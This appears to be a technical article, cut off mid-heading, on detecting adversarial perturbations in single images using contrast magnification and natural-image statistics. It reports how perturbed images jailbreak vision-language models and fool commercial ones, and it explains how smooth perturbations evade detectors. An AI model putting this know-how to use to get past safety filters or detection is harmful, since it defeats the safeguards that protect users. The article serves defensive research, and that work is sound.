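# Detecting adversarial perturbations in an image without access to the original

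## Adversarial perturbations and the missing original

An adversarial perturbation is a small change added to an image to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. If x is the clean original and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial image is x' = x + δ. A person comparing x with x' will often see no difference.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep neural networks and coined the name "adversarial examples" for such images. It also reported that a perturbation computed against one network often fooled another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, but perturbations of about 0.06 made each of those networks misread every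 digit. The damage comes from the pattern of the change, and a harmful pattern can be weaker than harmless noise, so perturbations are hard to detect by measuring how noisy an image is.

### How large a perturbation is

A greyscale image normally stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). These are its grey levels. Take four neighbouring pixels and two ways of altering them:

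| | Pixel values | Changes | L2 distortion | L-infinity distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 118, 120, 121, 119 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel altered a little | 120, 118, 123, 117 | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 4 | 2 |
| One pixel altered more | 118, 124, 121, 119 | 0, +4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

L2 distortion is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Four changes of 2 give √16 = 4, and so does a single change of 4. L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 means eight grey levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe both measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, along with a third that counts the altered pixels, and warn that none matches human perception perfectly.

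The gap between L-infinity and L2 distortion widens as images grow. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting each value by one grey level produces an L-infinity distortion of 1 grey level and an L2 distortion of about 388.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect of adversarial perturbations to this kind of accumulation. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If every pixel moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way, and changed a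 network's classification of a panda photograph with a step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. They called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking data.

### How attackers find perturbations

For any image, one can calculate how much a neural network's error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. This list of sensitivities is the gradient with respect to the image. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the network's weights and reduce its error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels, so that the error grows or the score of some chosen wrong answer rises. Someone without access to the target model can do the calculation on another model and hope that the perturbation transfers. Five attacks come up again and again in research on detection:

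- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its type, takes many such steps and keeps the result within a set limit.
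- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after its two authors, trades the size of the perturbation against its success in a single optimisation.
- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed as the minimum test for any new defence, runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning.

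The choice of attack matters a great deal when interpreting a detector's results, because attacks produce perturbations of very different sizes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on GoogLeNet, a classifier of everyday photographs. When they set FGSM to the smallest step that fooled the network on 90% of images, its perturbations averaged 4.7% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 0.19% for DeepFool. A detector that catches FGSM's perturbations may well miss DeepFool's. Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shifts it by at most one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit file can store.

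### Perturbed images and current models

Much of this work dates from the 2010s and concerns classifiers that assign a single label to an image. The weakness persists in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. At Florida International University, Md Jueal Mia and Hadi Amini made images that bypass these models' safeguards. According to the university's own account, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), the images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

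In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) gave the models BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the replies automatically. The share of replies flagged as harmful in any way rose from 33.7% with a clean image to 69.2% with a perturbed one on BLIP-2, and from 28.0% to 66.4% on MiniGPT-4.

Both are older open models, and the perturbations were larger than the university's word "microscopic" suggests. Mia and Amini measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Their adversarial image for BLIP-2 scored 0.474 against its clean original. A PGD-style attack with a limit of 16 grey levels per pixel scored 0.598, so by this measure it altered the picture less. An image changed as much as theirs ought to be among the easier ones to detect.

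Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them with images meant to make the model describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. The researchers computed the perturbations without querying the target models, and increasing a model's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models describe a dog when given an adversarial image of a panda.

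### The detection problem

A defender who had the clean original could subtract it from the suspect image and examine the difference. Usually the defender has only the suspect image, such as an upload or a picture that a software agent has fetched from a web page. Reference-free detection is the task of deciding from that image alone whether it is clean or perturbed.

A defender who has only the image x' = x + δ cannot solve for the original x or the perturbation δ, because countless pairs of x and δ add up to the same x'. For example, the altered row 120, 118, 123, 117 in the table above could also be a row of untouched pixels. Every detection method that works without the original therefore assumes something about either how clean images behave or what traces attacks leave, and it is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

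Detection is a narrower task than defence in general. In their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) separate detectors from defences that try to make a model classify an image correctly whether or not it carries a perturbation. A detector only has to flag the perturbed image and does not need to recover δ or the right label.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an image counts as perturbed. The true-positive rate is the share of perturbed images that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three perturbed ones score 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three perturbed images and no clean ones. With the threshold at 0.33, it flags all three perturbed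 images but also one clean one. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the matching false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every image has a true-positive rate of 100%.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random perturbed image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The six scores above allow nine pairings of a perturbed image with a clean one. The perturbed image scores higher in eight of them, which gives an AUC of 0.89. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of perturbed images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

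Papers also disagree about which images to count when computing the detection rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, leaving out perturbed images that failed to fool the model. That makes sense for someone protecting the model, but the rate over all perturbed images is more natural for someone who wants to know whether an image has been perturbed. Both rates are usually measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker, who designs the perturbation to fool both the model and the detector, can lower both rates.

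### What counts as working from one image

A detector that works without the original at test time can still be trained on originals. For example, a researcher can take ten thousand clean photographs, perturb each one, and train a detector on all twenty thousand images. The detector learns from matched pairs, but in use it receives a single image. Aldahdooh and colleagues call this supervised detection, and call a detector unsupervised if it learns from clean images alone. Both kinds are reference-free in the sense that matters to a defender, since neither needs the original of the image being checked. Supervised detectors carry the extra risk of learning patterns specific to the attacks in their training set.

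A test on a batch of images is another matter, and it is easy to mistake its results for something stronger than they are. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy to compare two sets of inputs. One takes a family of functions, averages each function over the first set and over the second, and looks for the function whose two averages lie furthest apart:

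MMD = max over f of (average of f over set 1 − average of f over set 2)

If both sets come from the same source, even the largest gap should be small. Grosse and her co-authors resampled the data 10,000 times and declared the sets different if chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. With 50 handwritten digits perturbed by FGSM, the test succeeded in all 200 trials. It needed 100 digits for an attack that alters only a few pixels per digit, and even 500 were too few for an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel on average.

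Those results look less impressive given the size of the perturbations. The FGSM step was 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 70 grey levels, which is clearly visible. The statistic also rises with changes unrelated to attacks, so a large value is evidence that two sets differ but doesn't show why. It was 0.105 for unmodified digits, 0.281 for FGSM with a step of 0.07, and 0.306 for digits that were only mirrored.

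More important here, the test cannot assess an individual image. Grosse and colleagues call this its main limitation, because one example is too little to estimate the distribution it came from. The defender may learn that a batch contains adversarial images without learning which ones they are. For single inputs, they proposed adding an extra output class to the classifier and training it to assign perturbed examples to that class. On handwritten digits, this caught more than 99% of FGSM images and about 84% of those from the attack that alters few pixels. They add that other researchers had already shown that this approach is vulnerable to stronger, optimisation-based attacks.

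The batch test did not work well on photographs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with six attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, and the original version failed to detect them. Their repaired version did much better, but it still needs a set of images, and it compares features that a trained classifier computes from the pixels instead of the pixels themselves.

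That last change takes the test into a separate line of research. When a neural network processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and many detectors look for unusual patterns in them. A perturbation that changes the network's output must also change its activations. But the defender needs access to the inside of a particular network, and the result describes that network's response to the image. A defender can compute statistics of the image itself from the pixels alone, without knowing which model the attacker targeted. Detectors that read activations therefore fall outside the subject.

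## Magnifying local contrast until the perturbation shows

The most direct way to examine the pixels of a suspect image is to make small irregularities stand out and then look at it. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) asked whether a person could recognise an adversarial image this way without a reference image. Their method, adversarial magnification, needs no training data or knowledge of the model under attack. It assumes that natural images are locally smooth, meaning that a pixel usually resembles its neighbours.

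Without magnified contrast, people often fail to notice a small perturbation in a single image. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 50 bird images to each of 330 people recruited online and asked whether each image was perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions: clean, and perturbed with L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People almost always missed the perturbation at 1 grey level, but flagged most of the images at 4 and over 80% of those at 8.

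Those rates probably overstate how well people can detect perturbations with the unaided eye. The participants had already seen examples of clean and perturbed images, and the 50 included the clean version of every photograph, so an attentive person could compare versions from memory. The results still suggest that magnification would be most useful at limits below about 4 grey levels.

### The formula

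For a greyscale image, adversarial magnification replaces each pixel as follows:

magnified value = (pixel − local mean) / (β × local deviation + (1 − β) × global deviation)

The local mean is an average of the pixels in the neighbourhood. Subtracting it removes the broad shading of the picture and leaves the fine variation, called the residual. The local deviation is the standard deviation of the residual around each pixel, so it is small in a clear sky and large in gravel. The global deviation is the standard deviation of the whole image. The formula divides by the local deviation, so it strengthens fine variation most where there is little of it.

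The parameter β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the local deviation contributes to the divisor. At β = 0 every residual has the same divisor, so the formula only removes the shading and changes the contrast uniformly. At β = 1 the divisor is the local deviation alone, which makes every area equally busy. Faint camera noise in a sky would then look as strong as gravel, and a perturbed sky would look no busier than a clean one. The division would also fail wherever neighbouring pixels are identical.

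Zhang and her co-authors set β to 0.8, so every divisor includes some of the global deviation. The formula can therefore make a residual at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as strong as dividing by the global deviation alone would, and it reaches that limit only in a perfectly flat area.

### An average that respects edges

An ordinary local average works badly at the edges of objects. Where a dark roof meets a bright sky, the average mixes roof and sky, and a roof pixel differs from that mixture by far more than a small perturbation would change it. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the local mean from a bilateral filter. Tomasi and Manduchi named this filter in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images* (1998), although the idea goes back to at least 1995.

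The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A neighbour gets a large weight only if it is both close by and similar in brightness:

weight = exp(−d² / 2s²) × exp(−v² / 2r²)

Here d is the distance between the two pixels and v is their difference in brightness. The widths s and r set how quickly the weight falls as d and v grow, respectively. Because the formula multiplies the distance and brightness terms, a nearby pixel with a very different brightness gets almost no weight.

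Suppose a row of five pixels crosses an edge and has grey levels of 100, 102, 98, 180 and 182. With r set to 10 grey levels and distance ignored for simplicity, the middle pixel has a weight of 1 in its own local mean, the pixels of 100 and 102 have weights of 0.98 and 0.92, and the two bright pixels have weights of practically zero. The bilateral mean is 99.9, compared with 132.4 for the ordinary mean. Subtracting the bilateral mean from the middle pixel leaves a residual of −1.9, about the size of a small perturbation. Subtracting the ordinary mean leaves −34.4, nearly all of which comes from the edge.

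Tomasi and Manduchi tested a bilateral filter on a step of 100 grey levels with random noise of standard deviation 10. With widths of 5 pixels and 50 grey levels, the filter averaged away the noise on both sides and kept the step sharp. The separation is less clean in photographs. *Bilateral Filtering* (Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues, 2009) shows a residual that contains visible image structure as well as noise, including fine textures nearly indistinguishable from noise. A perturbation ends up in the same residual.

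The local deviation at a pixel is the square root of the average squared residual over its neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues compute this average with a guided version of the bilateral filter, which takes its weights from the brightness of the suspect image rather than from the squared residuals. A roof pixel's deviation then depends mainly on other roof pixels, even when the sky is only a pixel away. Paris and colleagues call this a cross or joint bilateral filter. Photography researchers introduced it to smooth a noisy picture taken without flash, using a cleaner flash picture of the same scene to locate the edges.

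For colour images, the method filters the red, green and blue values separately but measures similarity from all three together, so it treats the same places as edges in every channel. Tomasi and Manduchi had shown that smoothing the channels independently left a pink-purple band where a red jacket met a blue sky.

### Two obstacles to reproducing it

The published formula for the local deviation contains a misprint. Both the preprint and the journal version, *Smooth adversarial examples* (2020), give the averaged squares an exponent of minus one half, but a standard deviation needs plus one half. If the averaged square is 0.0001, the correct deviation is 0.01, but the printed exponent gives 100. Flat areas would then have the largest divisors and come out dimmest, the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

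The width of the brightness part of the filter is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues set both widths to 5. For distance this presumably means 5 pixels, but they define brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so 5 is five times the difference between black and white. In a greyscale image, even a black pixel and a white pixel would then get a similarity weight of 0.98, and the filter would behave almost exactly like an ordinary Gaussian blur. Edges would again leave large residuals, although the local deviation would rise with the residuals and limit how strongly the edges showed.

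If the 5 means grey levels instead, the filter averages only pixels of very similar brightness, and the method could erase the perturbation it is supposed to expose. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels in a flat area by 8 grey levels and lowers the other half by 8. Raised and lowered pixels then differ by 16 levels, which gives a similarity weight of only 0.006. The local mean at a raised pixel is therefore also almost 8 levels too high, and subtracting it leaves about a tenth of a grey level. The scale from 0 to 1 seems more likely, because the same paper also uses a bilateral filter with a brightness width of 0.2 as a defence, and a width of 0.2 grey levels would do nothing. Implementers should test both settings on images with a known perturbation.

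### Why flat areas give a perturbation away

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, β is 0.8 and the global deviation is 0.2. Compare a flat area, where the only variation is a ripple of 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels), with a textured area where the deviation is 0.1:

| | Flat area | Textured area |
|---|---|---|
| Local deviation | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Local part of the divisor | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
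| Global part of the divisor | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Divisor | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| Contrast relative to division by the global deviation | 0.2 / 0.048 ≈ 4.2 times | 0.2 / 0.12 ≈ 1.7 times |

The formula strengthens variation in the flat area about 2.5 times as much as in the textured one. But most of the difference in visibility comes from what the perturbation has to compete with. Suppose an attacker adds the same perturbation, with a deviation of 0.01, to a patch of sky and a patch of gravel. The sky already has a natural deviation of 0.003 and the gravel has one of 0.1. If the perturbation is unrelated to the natural variation, the two combine by adding their squares and taking the root:

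| | Sky | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation when clean | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Deviation when perturbed | 0.0104 | 0.1005 |
| Deviation after magnification, clean | 0.07 | 0.833 |
| Deviation after magnification, perturbed | 0.22 | 0.835 |

After magnification, the sky shows three times as much variation as it should, but the change in the gravel is not visible. The method is therefore well suited to images with large flat areas and poorly suited to close-ups of fur or foliage.

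Experiments with unmagnified images support this account. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) compared a standard attack, which takes repeated small gradient steps over the whole image, with a version that altered only pixels in complicated regions. To find those regions, they sorted the grey values around each pixel into bands and computed the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels in each band. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels fall into one band and 2 if they spread evenly over four. A region counted as complicated if its entropy was above a fixed threshold.

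Göpfert and his co-authors then showed 35 people pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two were identical. Each pair contained one of 80 photographs and either an identical copy, the version produced by the standard attack, or the version produced by the modified attack. On average, participants judged fewer than half of the standard adversarial images identical to the originals, but more than half of the modified ones. The difference was very large by the usual statistical measures.

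The paper concludes that people do not perceive the modified images as different from the originals, which is a little too strong. Participants called pairs of original and modified images identical significantly less often than they did pairs of identical images. The paper also acknowledges some artefacts around pronounced edges. Every participant saw the original alongside the modified image, so the study measures how visible the changes are in a comparison, not directly how well someone would judge a single image.

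The same weakness affects perturbations that people add to protect themselves. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters digital artworks to make it harder for AI systems to mimic an artist's style. Its developers warn that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

### The evidence for magnification

Zhang and colleagues support their method by showing a photograph, its magnified version, and magnified versions of six adversarial images made from it by different attacks, including their own. The popular attacks leave noisy patterns that are easy to see after magnification. One of these is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. Its shape is clear enough for a reader to match it to a pattern other researchers had already published. In a case like this, magnification can both reveal an attack and suggest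 which one it was.

This shows that magnification can work, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues did not ask viewers to sort magnified images into clean and perturbed, so the method has no measured true-positive or false-positive rate. The pictures also make the task look easier than it is, because the magnified clean photograph sits beside the others. A defender would see only one magnified image and have to know from experience what a clean one looks like.

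False alarms could be a serious problem. Camera noise, film grain and JPEG artefacts are also fine variations, and the formula strengthens them as much as a perturbation of the same size, so a grainy but untouched photograph of a sky might look suspicious. Göpfert and colleagues remark that people quickly learn to recognise the typical patterns left by attacks on a particular network, so practice may help. A survey like Redgrave and Czajka's would measure how much practice helps if it used magnified images and showed each participant only one version of each photograph.

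### Perturbations as smooth as the image

Zhang and colleagues developed magnification mainly to expose a weakness in existing attacks and then designed an attack without that weakness. The perturbation in their smooth adversarial examples matches the local smoothness of the clean original. It changes gradually in flat areas, may be noisy in textured areas, and may jump at edges.

The attack links neighbouring pixels of the clean original, strongly if they are similar and weakly if they are not, and requires the perturbation to vary smoothly along the strong links. A bilateral filter also sets its weights by closeness and similarity. In a sky, the attack shifts neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount. The local mean shifts with them, so subtracting it cancels most of the perturbation. In gravel, the perturbation can be rougher, but the natural variation masks it.

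The paper compares this with digital watermarking, in which a publisher hides an identifying signal in an image. Textures and outlines can conceal a strong watermark, whereas changes to flat areas leave noticeable artefacts. People who hide secret messages in images similarly favour texture, to escape steganalysis.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs, with full knowledge of the two classifiers they were attacking. They built it on the Carlini-Wagner attack and compared it with the ordinary version, as well as with a form of PGD that limits L2 distortion. Success is the share of correctly classified images that the attack made the network misread, and the distortion is an average over the successes:

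| Attack | Success on InceptionV3 | Mean L2 distortion | Success on ResNetV2 | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 4.91 | 0.99 | 9.84 |
| Smooth Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 5.99 |
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 3.63 |

On InceptionV3, the smooth version succeeded as often as the ordinary one, but its mean L2 distortion was about 39% lower (3.00 compared with 4.91). For a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, the usual input size for that network, these distortions correspond to typical changes of about 1.5 and 2.4 grey levels per value. The smooth perturbation stayed invisible in the magnified example.

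Zhang and colleagues had expected smoothing to increase the distortion, so the reduction surprised them. A partial explanation may be that the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack was performing well below its potential, since PGD needed much less distortion than either version. Smoothing avoided extra distortion only when the optimisation accounted for it from the start. When they instead filtered each step of PGD, its distortion on InceptionV3 rose from 1.80 to 2.10, its success fell to 0.96, and the perturbations were visible on some photographs.

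L2 distortion is a poor guide to visibility, so the perturbations were also scored by most apparent distortion, which compares an altered image with its clean original. An earlier study had found that this measure matched people's judgements best among the fifteen it tested. The smooth attack scored as less visible than the ordinary one on 93% of the photographs, and most of the exceptions had scores so low that both perturbations were practically imperceptible. In some cases the smooth perturbation was larger than the ordinary one but still less visible, because it followed the outlines of the picture. Viewed on its own, such a perturbation looked like a faint copy of the original.

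The smooth attack has disadvantages for the attacker. It took 205 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the ordinary attack, though the implementation had not been optimized for speed. Images with little texture also give the attacker fewer options, and one of the largest distortions occurred on a photograph that was flat along stripes. The smooth attack was also less effective against a version of InceptionV3 hardened by adversarial training (training on perturbed images), with a success rate of 0.75 compared with 0.95 for the ordinary attack.

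When the defender placed a bilateral filter in front of InceptionV3 without the attacker's knowledge, the smooth attack succeeded on 68% of images and the ordinary attack on 82%. But if only perturbations with an L2 distortion of at most 5 count as successes, the rates were 67% for the smooth attack and 50% for the ordinary one. The ordinary attack's higher total came from perturbations large enough to leave clearly visible artefacts.

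*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), which applies bilateral filters repeatedly to weaken perturbations, describes a similar limit. An ideal filter pushes an altered image back towards the set of natural images, so it can cancel a perturbation that moves the image far from that set but cannot fully suppress one that keeps it close. Magnification also relies on separating natural from unnatural detail, so it has trouble with the same perturbations.

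A perturbation can also escape detection by being smooth everywhere, whatever the image shows. In *SmoothFool*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020) made such perturbations and pointed out that an attacker could pass them off as natural effects such as shadows. They can therefore be considerably larger than usual, since it matters less whether anyone notices them. The magnification formula should reveal little of them. One of the paper's examples uses a smoothing filter 75 pixels wide. A local mean taken with a width of 5 pixels would follow such a gradual change almost exactly, so subtracting it would remove the perturbation along with the ordinary shading.

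Zhang and colleagues note that an algorithm might find statistical evidence of the change in their smooth adversarial image, although a person cannot tell the image from the original even with magnification. In the gravel example, the deviation rises by only 0.5%, which no viewer would notice, but a program that measured 100,000 unrelated pixels could estimate the deviation to within about 0.2%. The program would still need to know what deviation to expect from clean gravel. Detectors based on natural-image statistics try to provide that kind of baseline, starting from normalised values much like those that magnification displays.

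## Measuring departure from natural-image statistics

Photographs of very different scenes have similar pixel statistics once differences in brightness and contrast are removed. One way to remove them is to subtract from each pixel the average of its neighbourhood, then divide by the neighbourhood's standard deviation. Histograms of the resulting values have a similar shape for a beach and a street market, close to a Gaussian bell curve. Researchers call such regularities natural scene statistics. A detector can use them as a baseline, because an unusual histogram may be a sign that someone has altered the image.

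The idea comes from research on image quality. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) introduced BRISQUE, which scores a photograph's quality without an undistorted copy. Mittal and colleagues credit the observation about normalised brightness to earlier work by Ruderman. BRISQUE describes the histograms with a few numbers and learns from human ratings how those numbers relate to quality. On 779 distorted images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order. Structural similarity, which needs the original, reached 0.91.

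Each kind of distortion also changes the histogram differently. Blur sharpens the peak, for example, while random noise thins the tails. A classifier using BRISQUE's numbers identified the type of distortion correctly 88.6% of the time overall and 100% for random noise. This made the same numbers a natural choice for detecting adversarial perturbations, although a perturbation can be much weaker than the distortions people rated.

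### From an image to eighteen numbers

Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, built a detector from BRISQUE's measurements. It first normalises every pixel:

normalised value = (pixel − local mean) / (local deviation + C)

The results are called mean-subtracted contrast-normalised (MSCN) coefficients. The local mean and standard deviation come from a square of 7 by 7 pixels, in which pixels nearer the centre count more. The constant C prevents division by zero in flat areas. Mittal and his co-authors set it to 1 for brightness values from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

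The second step fits a curve called a generalised Gaussian to the histogram of coefficients:

height at x = k / (2wΓ(1/k)) × exp(−(|x| / w)^k)

The gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, makes the area under the curve equal 1. The width w stretches or narrows the curve, and k sets its shape. At k = 2 it is the ordinary bell curve. *FOVQA* (2021), a paper on video quality, gives this value of k for natural images. At k = 1 the peak is sharper and the tails are heavier, and at large k the top is nearly flat.

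The detector can find k from one ratio, the square of the coefficients' average magnitude divided by the average of their squares. This ratio is 0.50 for k = 1 and 0.64 for k = 2, and it approaches 0.75 as k grows. The detector keeps the shape k and the variance from this fit.

In the third step, the detector measures how neighbouring coefficients relate by multiplying each one by its neighbours to the right, below, and diagonally down to the right and left. A product is positive if both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker, and negative if they differ. The histograms of these products are lopsided, so the detector fits a version of the curve with separate widths on the left and right. Each of the four directions contributes a shape, a mean and two variances, which adds 16 numbers and brings the total to 18.

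Finally, a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, learns to use those 18 numbers to tell clean images from perturbed ones.

### A patch worked by hand

Suppose a patch of 4 by 4 pixels brightens slightly from left to right, and a chessboard perturbation then raises and lowers alternate pixels by 2 grey levels. For simplicity, the calculation below uses the plain mean and standard deviation of the whole patch, with C = 1. The mean is 120 both before and after the perturbation.

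| | Clean original | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, rows 1 and 3 | 118, 119, 121, 122 | 120, 117, 123, 120 |
| Pixels, rows 2 and 4 | 118, 119, 121, 122 | 116, 121, 119, 124 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 2.55 |
| Coefficients, rows 1 and 3 | −0.77, −0.39, 0.39, 0.77 | 0, −0.85, 0.85, 0 |
| Coefficients, rows 2 and 4 | −0.77, −0.39, 0.39, 0.77 | −1.13, 0.28, −0.28, 1.13 |
| Average horizontal product | 0.15 | −0.24 |
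| Average vertical product | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Average product on each diagonal | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Pixels that share a side receive opposite changes, which makes the horizontal and vertical products negative on average. The diagonal products grow because diagonal neighbors receive the same change. Natural images rarely combine negative horizontal and vertical products with large diagonal ones, so the fitted means and variances differ from their usual values.

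Real perturbations are less regular than a chessboard, so their effect is usually weaker. The smooth adversarial examples that escape magnification may hardly affect the products, but Kherchouche and his co-authors did not test them.

### Near-perfect scores, then much lower ones

Kherchouche and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures, 32 by 32) and Tiny-ImageNet (colour pictures, 64 by 64). They trained each one on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images perturbed by PGD. The tests also included two attacks absent from the training set, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner.

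The detectors detected every successful attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, they missed 2% of the Carlini-Wagner images, the hardest case. The false-positive rates were 1.9% on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, and the AUC was about 0.997 or higher throughout.

These attackers knew the classifier but did not try to fool the detector. The paper also tests its whole defence, which includes a filter for cleaning flagged images, against an attack that takes the filter into account, but that attack did not try to lower the detector's score either. An adaptive attacker would have a great deal of freedom, because they could choose the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and would have to keep only 18 numbers close to their usual values.

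The detector did much worse in other researchers' comparisons, even against attackers who did not know about it. Aldahdooh and colleagues retested an earlier version, from *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics* by Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues (2020). Three of the review's four authors had helped to develop it, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They again trained it only on PGD with L-infinity limits, but used six strengths from 8 to 128 grey levels. The table gives some of their results, including those for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

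| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit of 16 grey levels | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| PGD, limit of 16 grey levels | 93.2% | 99.9% | 83.7% |
| PGD, limit of 8 grey levels | 57.1% | 95.5% | 58.2% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 0.5 | 13.7% | 0.5% | 21.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity version | 27.5% | 11.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepFool | 50.2% | 58.8% | 27.2% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 6.6% | 0.5% | about 22% |

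Against PGD with an L2 limit, the detector flagged perturbed images on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet about as often as clean ones. These perturbations were small. An L2 distortion of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typically changes each value by about 2.3 grey levels on SVHN and 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. The review's remark that training on L-infinity PGD seems to generalise well to PGD with other limits is fair for MNIST, where the detector caught 62% to 99% of such images, but not for the colour datasets.

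Training on strong perturbations may have made the detector worse at recognising weak ones. That could explain why it caught only 57.1% of the PGD images at 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, when the 2021 paper reported 100% at almost the same limit. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the detector also scored much lower than in the 2021 paper in a comparison that trained it at 8 grey levels alone.

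That comparison, *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), subjected each image to several attacks and counted a detection as successful only if the detector flagged every version that fooled the classifier. Under this rule, the detector's AUC was 0.907 on MNIST and 0.718 on CIFAR-10. Catching 95% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images meant wrongly flagging 66.1% of the clean ones. Even when the researchers considered one attack objective at a time, the average AUC for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 was only 0.74 to 0.77.

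It was still the best of the five detectors they tested on CIFAR-10, and they called it the most general. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) uses it for comparison as the strongest existing supervised method. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) reported that combining several detectors gave higher and more consistent performance, but their detectors need the classifier's outputs as well as the image.

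There is less evidence on larger photographs. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the 2020 version detected 84% of Carlini-Wagner images on the full ImageNet collection, with a false-positive rate of 6.2%. With more pixels, larger images should give steadier estimates of the 18 numbers, but the attack was still not easy to detect.

### A fitted number in place of the eye

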